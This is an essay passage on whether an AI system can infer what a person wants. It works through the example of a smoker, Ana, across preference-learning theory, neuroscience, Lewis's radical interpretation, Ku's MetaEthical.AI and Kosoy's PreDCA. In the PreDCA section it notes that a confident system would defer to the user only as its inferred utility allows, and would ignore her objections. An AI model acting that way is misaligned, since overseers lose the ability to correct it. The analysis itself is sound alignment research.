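A variation on their example erases the names from the program for love. The program now computes a number $q$ from Bob's behaviour and calls if $q$ is below one half. Alice's motive depends on what $q$ represents. If it is the chance that Alice wins, she is trying to lose. If it is the chance that Bob has the better hand, she calls because she expects to win, and she wants the money.

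The reader could test how $q$ responds and find that it falls when Bob acts confidently. $q$ must then be Alice's chance of winning if she takes confidence as a sign of good cards, or Bob's if she takes it as a sign of bluffing. So the reader needs to know what Alice believes about confident people to work out from the program what she wants, and a mistake about her beliefs would lead the reader to infer the opposite motive.

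A real brain would contain more clues, since $q$ would also affect things like Alice's heartbeat and what she told her friends afterwards. We could also watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could use this evidence to work out whether she wanted love or money, but only because we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret people.

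### The missing labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. An observer with black-box access can see what the agent does in response to any input, and so can work out its policy. An observer with white-box access can also see the algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels that identify parts of the algorithm as beliefs, preferences or the module that selects actions. A mechanistic model provides white-box access to Ana. Her neighbours can see only what she does, but they can supply some of the labels from their ordinary understanding of people.

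Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and preferring simple ones is a good way to choose between them. Simplicity helps much less in deciding which parts of an algorithm to label as beliefs, preferences or action selection. Suppose an algorithm has three modules. Observations feed into two of them, beliefs and preferences, and these feed into an action selector. Swapping the labels on beliefs and preferences leaves the connections between the modules unchanged. We could also shrink both modules to wires that only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This labelling, which is another form of the indifferent planner, is simpler than a sensible one because we don't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

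One objection is that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. A description of a hockey match, for instance, is shorter if it stores each team's aim in one place, because only those entries have to change when the teams change ends after the first period. This is a good reason to expect a short description of Ana to have modules, but a weaker reason to expect a boundary between what she wants and what gets in her way. If the same circuit makes her reach for food when she is hungry and for cigarettes at the shop, a short description would keep the two together, although her neighbours would call only the cigarettes a lapse.

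The labels could have more content. For example, Armstrong suggests that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. Ana's wish to quit has lasted for months, so it seems to fit that description better than a craving that fades by the time she gets home. But her tendency to crave cigarettes at the shop has lasted for years, so it fits the description too.

### Changing what actions lead to

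*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and proposes an experiment that doesn't require anyone to label the agent beforehand. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

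In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. It starts heading left. It also does so if they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. Its direction depends on what its movements lead to, so the method classes the direction as a decision.

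The method also separates what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat on its own fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. It passes when considered together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooler. Humans pass reliably, and experimenters can tell them what has changed.

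A mechanistic model of Ana would be well suited to this method, which requires experiments that change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Such experiments are far easier to run in a simulation than in a city. The system could alter the simulated world, let the simulated Ana learn of the change, and compare how her body moved, all without needing a concept of wanting. Even a system that found the device description of Ana more probable could discover in this way that she counts as an agent.

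Nobody has run such an experiment, but we can guess at the results. If Ana heard that the shop now sold only packs without nicotine, she would walk past. If she heard that smoking was harmless after all, she would still buy a pack but no longer throw it away. This would suggest that she buys cigarettes for the nicotine and throws them away for her health. If she simply enjoyed buying cigarettes and throwing them away, we would have no reason to expect either change.

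However, the method groups decisions into agents according to the goals they share. Her purchase responds only to nicotine and her trip to the bin only to health, so the method would find two perfectly rational agents. It couldn't identify her as one agent with a weakness for cigarettes, because it assumes that every agent always does what is best for its goals. Kenton and colleagues report the opposite error in a game where a human and a helpful robot share a goal, which leads the method to treat them as one agent.

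The results also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the thing an agent values, the method assigns the value to that thing's causes. If they left out health, for example, they would conclude that Ana values having packs in her bin.

These experiments reveal only parts of her complete policy, and even the complete policy is compatible with every reward function. They give a definite answer because someone has assumed that she optimises and listed what she might be optimising.

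### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

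where $\pi_\beta$ is the probability that a noisy optimiser would make that decision, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so four times in five scores 0.19.

Since $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but leave it out for simplicity. The numbers are the same whether an animal seeks the cheese or flees it, so a convention is needed to distinguish the two.

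Suppose Ana buys a pack nine times in ten at the shop and throws it away nine times in ten at home, and we apply the measure to the goal of being without cigarettes. Scored separately, each place gives 0.37, with a negative $\beta$ at the shop and a positive one at home. If a single $\beta$ has to cover both places, weighted equally, its best value is zero, and so is her score. The measure then gives her highly regular behaviour the same score as a series of coin tosses.

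A deterministic system also gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about outcomes, not about the system's own actions. This would exclude the greedy account of Ana, and also the possibility that a person dances for the sake of dancing.

Another measure, from Xu and Rivera (2024) in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, is whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward very few outcomes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses its capabilities to complete a task, and reports that most models are not fully goal-directed. By that standard, Ana is not fully directed at quitting, because she can walk past the shop and doesn't. But the evaluators choose the task, whereas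 a system trying to help Ana has to find out her goal.

MacDermott and colleagues think looking inside a system might eventually work better than any of these behavioural measures. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, they might see which outcomes the network aims at, and that finding might still hold in new conditions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that knowing a system's mechanisms won't yield an objective measure of its goals either. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so no single inner pattern identifies it. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow.

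They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligent system could learn from a brain, because the classifier was given only the raw weights. A system with a working model of Ana could also run the model and see which parts respond to cigarettes.

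Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Ana might likewise want to stop smoking, to avoid cancer or to stop worrying her colleague, and a drug that prevented cancer would satisfy only the second wish. The simulation could show how she would react to the drug, but her reaction might depend on how someone described it to her. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study in which brain cells in mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. If Ana's brain works like that, it may guide her towards a goal without containing anything that represents the goal.

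### What neuroscientists have found

Brains contain signals that behave much as one would expect preferences to. In a study published in 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some cells fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others according to the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on where the juices appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes. Padoa-Schioppa's group later shifted monkeys' choices by stimulating the region electrically, so the signals probably help to cause the choices. Brain scans of people show similar signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle of the frontal lobes.

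To recognise cells that carry value, the researchers first had to infer from the monkey's choices how much it valued each juice. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and three drops of water, for instance, a drop of apple juice counts as three times as valuable as a drop of water. This method is reasonable for thirsty monkeys, but it assumes that they choose what they value more. The recordings therefore can't provide independent evidence for that assumption, which is the one in doubt in Ana's case.

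Dopamine cells, which lie deeper in the brain, carry another kind of signal. Wolfram Schultz found that they fire in a burst when a monkey receives juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the cells respond to the light and no longer to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing dips. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this matches the prediction error that some reinforcement learning programs use to learn:

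$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V$ is the future reward expected from a situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If the juice is worth 1 and nothing follows it, $\delta$ is 1 when the juice is a surprise, 0 when the monkey fully expects it, and −1 when the monkey expects juice and gets none.

The equation seems to let a system read a reward function out of a brain. A system that could measure $\delta$, $\gamma$ and the two values of $V$ could calculate $r$ without any of the formal proposals for extracting a utility function. But nicotine acts directly on dopamine cells. In David Redish's 2004 model of addiction, a drug adds an amount to $\delta$ that no prediction can cancel, so the value of whatever led to the drug keeps rising. A system that calculated $r$ from Ana's dopamine would get a very high value for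 cigarettes. It would still have to decide whether they are worth that much to her or whether nicotine has distorted the signal. Behaviour left the same question open because it showed only the sum of a reward and a craving.

In his research, Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward and its cues exert. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he doesn't mean a considered wish, such as a wish to quit.

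In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested this distinction on mutant mice that had only 10% of the usual amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, and so had 70% more dopamine between their nerve cells. When the mice had to run along a runway to reach a sweet reward, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and learned the task in fewer trials. The researchers also gave the mice sugar solution and counted the facial reactions, such as licking movements, that mice and human babies show to sweet tastes. The mutants showed no more of these than ordinary mice. The extra dopamine made them pursue sugar harder but apparently didn't make them enjoy it more.

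If the same is true of Ana, the shop's sign could make her "want" a cigarette that she would hardly enjoy. The craving may also be able to disappear while the pleasure remains. Nasir Naqvi and colleagues reported in 2007 on 69 smokers who had suffered brain damage. Nineteen had damage to the insula, a region involved in conscious urges, and 12 of them quit immediately and easily, without relapsing or feeling further urges, compared with 4 of the other 50. The study is small and relies on patients' memories, but it suggests that craving has its own mechanism in the brain. Ana's behaviour could not show this, because a drug that stopped her buying cigarettes might have removed either the craving or the pleasure.

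A 2009 experiment on dieters by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel comes closer to Ana's problem. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for healthiness. In a brain scanner, they then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral on both scales, knowing that one of their choices would count. The researchers compared 19 people who showed self-control with 18 who didn't. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched how strongly people favoured a food when they chose. This activity reflected both taste and health in the people with self-control, but only taste in the others. Another region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people resisted temptation, and seemed to adjust the value signal in the ventromedial region.

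All 37 were on a diet. A system that treated the value signal as their preference would conclude that health didn't matter to 18 of them. It would presumably find that Ana prefers to buy cigarettes when she is at the shop and to bin them when she is at home. This is the greedy decomposition again, with its reward function now located in her brain.

### Which part is the preference?

Nobody has measured these quantities in Ana, but the experiments suggest what a system might find and what it would do if it treated each one as her preference.

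| Quantity in Ana's brain | Likely finding | What a machine maximising it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Value signal at the moment of choice | Favours buying at the shop and binning at home | Help her buy packs and bin them |
| "Wanting" | Strong near the sign | Put up more signs |
| "Liking" | Perhaps quite weak for cigarettes | Offer her something she enjoys more |
| Her remembered plan to quit | Opposes buying a pack | Suggest a different street |

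The list is short, which is progress. Ana's behaviour was compatible with every reward function, including one that rewards only owning a lighthouse, but nothing in her brain steers her towards lighthouses. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, but stimulating value cells in monkeys changes what they choose. The greedy planner with a reward for following her policy would need some part of her brain to work out what she was going to do and then reward her for doing it. Simplicity could not exclude these degenerate readings, but they lose their support if we require the planner and the reward function to correspond to working parts of the brain.

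The sign-flipped reading is harder to rule out. On this reading, the value cells signal how bad each option is, and the circuits downstream choose the worst. This is absurd, but the wiring alone doesn't show that, because both this reading and the ordinary one fit the same cells and connections. We reject it because we assume that animals mostly pursue what is good for them as they see it, and that licking movements express pleasure.

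Requiring a preference to correspond to a part of the brain is also an assumption, and not everyone accepts it. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful and accurate, although the program contained no such rule. Ana's wish to quit could be like this, spread over the way she talks, plans and feels about the packs in her bin. A search for separate parts might then find her craving, which has fairly specific machinery, and miss her wish.

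Even a perfect brain scan would only measure each quantity in the table more precisely. It wouldn't show which one a helper should act on. Most people would act on Ana's plan to quit, but they wouldn't choose the plan in every case. Someone with anorexia may have a firm, long-standing plan to eat almost nothing, and most people who wanted to help her would act on her hunger instead.

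## Could explicit principles of interpretation fix what a person wants?

People who would act on Ana's plan but not on the plan of someone with anorexia must be relying on some principles, even if few of them could state any. If someone wrote the principles down, a machine with a complete mechanistic model of a person could apply them. The philosopher David Lewis made an influential attempt in *Radical Interpretation* (1974).

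### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know the masses and charges of his particles, how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, his whole physical history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. We know nothing about what he believes, wants or means, and have to work this out from the physical facts. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he introduces a "mighty knower" with perfect physical knowledge to dramatise that question rather than to set a practical task. A superintelligent system with an exact model of Ana would come close to being a mighty knower.

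The mighty knower also needs principles that connect the two sets of facts. Lewis takes them from the common-sense theory of persons, the platitudes everyone relies on about how people's beliefs, desires, words and actions are related. He excludes scientific discoveries because a theory built on them would no longer be about what people call belief and desire. By this rule, a recording of Ana's dopamine cells could be evidence of what she wants, but it couldn't change what "wanting" means.

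Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis spells this out using expected utility, the sum of the values a person places on an action's possible results, each weighted by how likely he thinks that result is. The expected utility of what Karl does must be at least as high as that of any other option he has.

This still allows different combinations of beliefs and desires to explain the same choice. Suppose an unopened pack is worth 5 to Ana because she could give it to a friend. Let $p$ be how likely she thinks she is to smoke it if she keeps it, and $h$ how bad she thinks that would be. Throwing it away makes sense if $ph > 5$. She could expect to smoke it and mildly dislike the prospect ($p = 0.9$, $h = 6$), or think it unlikely but dread it ($p = 0.1$, $h = 60$).

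The principle of charity narrows this down by requiring the interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis makes allowances for Karl's different history, so the interpreter can't simply give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. Instead, a single method of learning should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's beliefs given his. A single set of basic values should also lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects basic values, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. In Ana's case, if she has smoked nine of the last ten packs she kept, anyone in her place would expect to smoke the next one, so $p$ is about 0.9 and $h$ must be more than about 5.6.

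The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness requires that Karl and the people he talks to want to say only what is true and expect this of one another. Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules for what his sentences mean, which counts against a grammar in which "want" means "fear" on certain days. Manifestation requires that the sentences he is disposed to say normally express his beliefs, unless he has a special reason to deceive. The triangle principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. These principles let an interpreter treat the sounds "I want to quit" as evidence of something Ana believes about herself.

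The table applies three of the principles to five accounts of Ana. The assessments are an illustration and don't come from Lewis.

| Account of Ana | Rationalization | Charity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | Passes on a technicality, because all her options tie | Fails badly | Fails, because she has no wish to speak truly |
| She loves buying packs and binning them | Passes everywhere | Poor, because hardly anyone in her place would want this | Fails unless she has a reason to lie |
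| She wants to smoke, but acts against this at home and in conversation | Fails at home and in conversation | Fair | Fails |
| She wants to quit all day, but acts against this at the shop | Fails at the shop | Good | Passes |
| She wants a cigarette most when she is at the shop, and wants to be rid of them the rest of the time | Passes everywhere | Good | Passes |

Lewis's principles count heavily against the first three accounts, which Ana's complete policy could not exclude. But the last account satisfies them better than the one her neighbours would give. On that account, her desires change from moment to moment, which Lewis allows, so she always does what she most wants at the time and never has a lapse. A helper who accepts this account still has to decide whether to serve the desire she has for a minute at the shop or the one she has for the rest of the day.

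### Ana and others of her kind

Lewis later decided that he had posed the problem too individualistically. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In working 58Cs, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state causes. If a defective 58C got into the same state but the state didn't have its usual effects, we would still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

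He treats people the same way. The interpreter looks for a single scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states across a whole kind of creature and satisfies the principles best overall. Karl has whatever attitudes this scheme assigns to his states, even if another interpretation would fit him better if he were considered alone.

This could rescue the neighbours' account. Suppose a certain brain state leads most people to plan to quit smoking, throw their cigarettes away and walk past shops that sell them. Ana has this state and does the first two, but she stops at the shop and buys more. If we consider her as a human being, she still has the wish to quit at the shop, but it fails to have its normal effect, so her purchase is a lapse. Her wish might seem to disappear there if we considered her alone.

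However, Ana is also a smoker. If the same state fails in most smokers when they are in front of a shelf of cigarettes, then nothing has gone wrong by the standards of smokers. Lewis admits that it may be unclear whether to judge a person by a broader or a narrower kind she belongs to, and that her attitudes are then indeterminate to that extent. Comparing Ana with humans in general seems the natural choice, but someone would have to tell a machine to make it.

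### Whose standards of reason?

Lewis's version of charity depends on the interpreter's own opinions about what people ought to believe and want. He anticipates the objection and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would then interpret the same person in different ways.

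The problem is worse for a machine, which may share none of our values. If it applied charity by its own standards, it might conclude that Ana mainly wants more memory, because it considers that the sensible thing to want. To avoid this mistake, it would need basic human values as an input, but its task was to find out what people value. This circularity may not defeat the approach, since a rough description of what most people care about could be enough to interpret one person.

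Lewis takes much of the idea from Donald Davidson, who wanted an interpretation to make a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The two apply it in different orders. In Lewis's reconstruction, Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker believes, works out what they mean by balancing charity towards her beliefs against simple rules for her language, and turns to her desires later. Lewis prefers to work out beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. Davidson's interpreter would therefore presume early on that Ana believes what she says about wanting to quit, whereas Lewis's would have to explain the sounds she makes along with her trip to the shop. Lewis also thought people's desires should normally show in what they say, but he didn't see how to state this as a principle.

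Other philosophers doubt that interpretation needs charity. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about whether we know anything about the outside world could not arise, which he finds absurd. He criticizes charity about beliefs, but charity about desires carries a more practical risk, because an interpreter who presumes that people want sensible things may overlook an odd desire that someone really has.

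Lewis and Davidson hoped that an interpreter could rely largely on decision theory. It includes a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, an observer can deduce numbers from them that represent her degrees of belief and desire. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on existing theorems of this sort will either be left with several interpretations, be unable to interpret ordinary people, or need information that the physical facts don't provide. The axioms require, for instance, that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water, but real people aren't always so consistent. A preference for tea over coffee is also already a mental state with content, so the interpreter can't identify it from someone's movements alone. When Ana's hand closes on the left-hand pack, she may prefer that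 brand, the left-hand side or whatever is nearest.

J. R. G. Williams has defended radical interpretation while taking such problems seriously. In the 2015 Imperfect Cognitions interview *The Nature of Representation*, he describes arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can make sense of someone's actions, given her evidence, just as well as sensible ones. One of his examples is an agent who thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care either way. If Ana were such an agent, she would be indifferent to getting cancer in twenty years, and she might throw packs away because she dislikes seeing them on the kitchen counter.

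Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, begins with perception and intention, which he explains partly by the functions of the states involved. He then says that the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, where being rational includes responding properly to reasons as well as being consistent. Suppose Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. An interpreter could explain her hand movement perfectly by saying that she believes the tomato is a lump of mud and wants some mud. But what she sees gives her no reason to believe it is mud, so this interpretation makes her less rational than the ordinary one. Likewise, Ana has plenty of evidence that the world extends beyond her kitchen and the present week, and her future health gives her a reason to act.

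Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls Williams's book the "new leading edge" of work on how physical things come to represent anything. In addition to physical facts, Williams relies on facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and doesn't explain these in physical terms. This is awkward for an engineer, because a machine couldn't discover them by examining Ana more closely. Also, if the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, several interpretations may tie for the most rational.

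### Are the principles optional?

Charity and rationalization are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no observation of Ana could supply them.

Lewis, by contrast, thinks the principles implicitly define words like "belief" and "desire", so that nothing counts as a person's system of desires unless it more or less conforms to them. We learn from experience only that nearly every human being has such a system. Davidson holds that the principles are part of what it is to have a belief or a desire. If someone says that Ana's only wish is to own a lighthouse, despite everything she does, then on either view he is no longer talking about wishes, so his claim isn't a rival assumption about what she wants.

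This is a good answer to the lighthouse case because it explains why people find such interpretations absurd rather than merely improbable. It also implies that a degenerate decomposition fits Ana's policy without describing any preferences. But an engineer would still have to write this definition of "want" into the machine, because a system built to predict would have no reason to adopt it. The definition is also too loose to settle whether Ana has a lapse, since two accounts in the table that differ on this point both "more or less" conform to the principles.

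### Ku's search for a decision algorithm

June Ku has tried to turn principles like these into a program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces her proposal, MetaEthical.AI, which she wrote in a programming language based on set theory. Her starting point is almost the same as Lewis's. The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and Ku assumes unlimited computing power.

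The program first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, which describes the brain in terms of things like degrees of belief and preferences. A translation $f$ turns brain states into states of this algorithm. If $T$ is the step that the brain takes from one state to the next and $D$ is the corresponding step of the algorithm, the translation must satisfy

$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

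for every brain state $b$. For example, the program could let Ana's neurons run on from the moment she sees the sign and then translate the result as "decides to buy". It could also translate the first state into a craving and a belief that the shop is open, and calculate the decision from those. Both routes must lead to the same decision.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku lists further criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings well, have coherent beliefs, choose effective means to its ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible. The last criterion counts against an interpreter who reduces Ana's beliefs and preferences to a pair of wires and attributes everything else to machinery. Choosing the algorithm that makes the brain's owner look most reasonable is a formal version of the principle of charity.

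The next step is to say what the algorithm's symbols refer to. Ku starts with sensations, which refer to themselves, and builds other meanings from them by logic and causation. Ana's concept of a cigarette might be something like "whatever causes this smell and this relief".

Ku then looks for what she calls a rational utility function. People have preferences about what to do, but they also have higher-order standards for what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every way Ana's thinking could continue and combines the resulting preferences. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies her own higher-order standards, and if her values haven't changed for unrelated reasons such as noise, bias or association. If Ana's standards put health above cravings, a preference that nicotine had trained into her would count for less. Finally, the program uses a social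 welfare function, a rule for turning many rankings into one, to combine everyone's preferences.

One reader asked how the program could tell a distortion of Ana's values from the values themselves, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This criterion is clear, but someone with anorexia may have strict standards that favour not eating, and a change in values that satisfied them wouldn't count as a distortion. Another reader noted that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted the point and planned to rank gambles as well.

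In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter argued that preferences don't lie wholly inside the brain. A simple thermostat is a metal strip that opens or closes a switch, and nobody can tell what it is for without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a superintelligence whose first human had electrodes in his pleasure centres might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. If it first met people in their ancestral environment, it might say they value nutritious food, although their brains would be much the same. Ku replied that people refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations, and that this reasoning shows up in how their brains work. That may be right, but if Ana's concept of a cigarette is "whatever causes this relief", it might also include nicotine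 patches.

The same commenter asked who would find the decision algorithm a better explanation. Laplace's demon, much like Dennett's Martians, would have no use for the concept of wants, and the commenter would prefer to tell it, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". Ku's program doesn't depend on the demon's needs, because she instructs it to look for a decision algorithm whether or not this helps with prediction. Physics doesn't settle which criteria she should use or how to weigh compression against coherence, so someone still has to choose.

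The program is also far from practical. Ku acknowledges that it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate exactly. Even with an approximation, she says, the rest of the program might take absurdly long to run. She tested about 42% of its procedures automatically, mostly the simpler ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

### Kosoy's search for the user

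Vanessa Kosoy starts from hypotheses about the whole universe instead of a finished model of a brain. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations. Infra-Bayesianism generalises ordinary probability by allowing a hypothesis to leave some questions completely open. An operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running when the world would look different if the program had produced a different output. For example, if changing the answer to a calculation would change what appears on a screen, something in the world is doing that calculation.

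The next step is to find out which programs are agents and what they want. Let $G^*$ be the policy that a program follows and $U$ a possible utility function, which gives a number to how well any policy does. Kosoy measures how good the program is at pursuing $U$ by how rarely a random policy $\pi$ does at least as well:

$$g = -\log \Pr_\pi\left[U(\pi) \geq U(G^*)\right].$$

The probability that $U$ is the program's utility function is then proportional to

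$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi\left[U(\pi) \geq U(G^*)\right]},$$

where $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$. The penalty for complexity is there to stop the method from concluding that a table wants to be exactly the table it is, a goal that takes a very long description.

Kosoy's protocol, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), uses these tools to help whoever built the system. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the system from existing by acting differently. This includes the person who switched it on, and even her cat if it could have damaged the power cable beforehand. The system therefore has to decide which precursors are human, perhaps with a rough model of human cognition, and which of them is the user. One proposal is to pick the precursor whose actions and observations are most closely connected with the system's own. The system also discards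 any hypothesis with a hostile precursor, such as someone simulating the world to mislead it. Finally, it maximises the utility function that it infers the user had before the system existed, so that it can't make its job easier by changing what she wants. If there are several users, it maximises a combination of their utility functions.

Suppose Ana makes ten choices in a week, five at the shop and five at home, and the formula compares her with random policies that toss a fair coin for each choice. If her goal is to avoid cigarettes, she succeeds in five of the ten choices, and 62% of random policies do at least as well. If her goal is to buy cigarettes at the shop and throw them away at home, she succeeds every time, and only one random policy in 1,024 does as well. The evidence therefore favours the second goal by a factor of about 640, enough to outweigh nine extra bits of complexity,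 so the formula implies that Ana wants to buy cigarettes and throw them away. After a hundred choices in the same proportions, the evidence would outweigh about 99 extra bits.

This example leaves out most of what Ana does, and a goal about health might score better on the rest of her behavior. Kosoy's framework also counts some of the computation an agent does while deciding, so Ana's thoughts about quitting could be evidence too. But one commenter raised a more general version of the worry. If a policy covers more choices than there are bits in a description of someone's brain, the best-scoring goal might be to act exactly as that brain does. The commenter wasn't sure this would happen, and it depends on how the random policies are chosen.

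Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function will be somewhat ambiguous, and that the system can probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk. An arbitrary choice is harmless if the candidate utility functions nearly agree, but not if Ana quits under one and buys more packs under the other.

Kosoy lists other weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. For example, if a hypothesis implies that a certain person builds the system, supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, so the method can overlook her. Kosoy also has no concrete plan for a classifier that reliably recognises humans. And once the system is confident that it has identified the user, it will defer to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If Ana objected that the system had misunderstood her, it would have no independent reason to listen.

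### Could two interpretations fit equally well?

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation is indeterminate. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. He can translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and either fits everything the speaker says if he adjusts the rest of his translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the wider conclusion is that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

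Lewis accepts that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of their parts. This hardly matters to a helper, who would fetch the same object whether Ana asked for a pack or for undetached parts of a pack. He also accepts that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, different compromises between them can be equally good. His example is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief", and Ana's case is similar.

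Lewis refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it, since he would respond to any counterexample by looking for another principle. Dennett did not share this belief, and allowed that two observers could interpret the same person differently with no fact to settle which of them was right.

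Lewis suggests two ways to describe a person's attitudes when they are indeterminate. We can attribute to her only what all the best interpretations have in common, or everything that any of them includes. A cautious machine could do the first. The two best accounts of Ana differ on what she wants at the shop door, but both imply that in the morning she wants to be without cigarettes, and that she would probably feel less craving if she didn't pass the shelf. The machine could therefore suggest at breakfast that she take a different street, without deciding which account is true.

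### Value learning without true values

Steiner, who claims that wants exist only in an abstract model of a person, takes indeterminacy further in his essay sequence "Reducing Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimises for it. The last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, mentions dolphins that earn a reward for each piece of rubbish they bring in, and so may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces.

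The law usually leads to a pessimistic argument when applied to value learning. Suppose people have a fixed set of true values and a machine learns something very close to them. If the machine optimises hard enough, it will probably reach a state of the world where the learned values diverge from the true ones and people are worse off, so only a perfect match would be safe.

Steiner rejects the first premise. People are physical systems, and anyone who infers a person's preferences from such a system has to decide which atoms belong to her, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. Different choices give different answers, and no choice is privileged. Several accounts of what Ana wants can therefore all be acceptable models of the same body. Steiner adds that a machine needn't assign each account a probability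 of being the true one, because there may be no true one.

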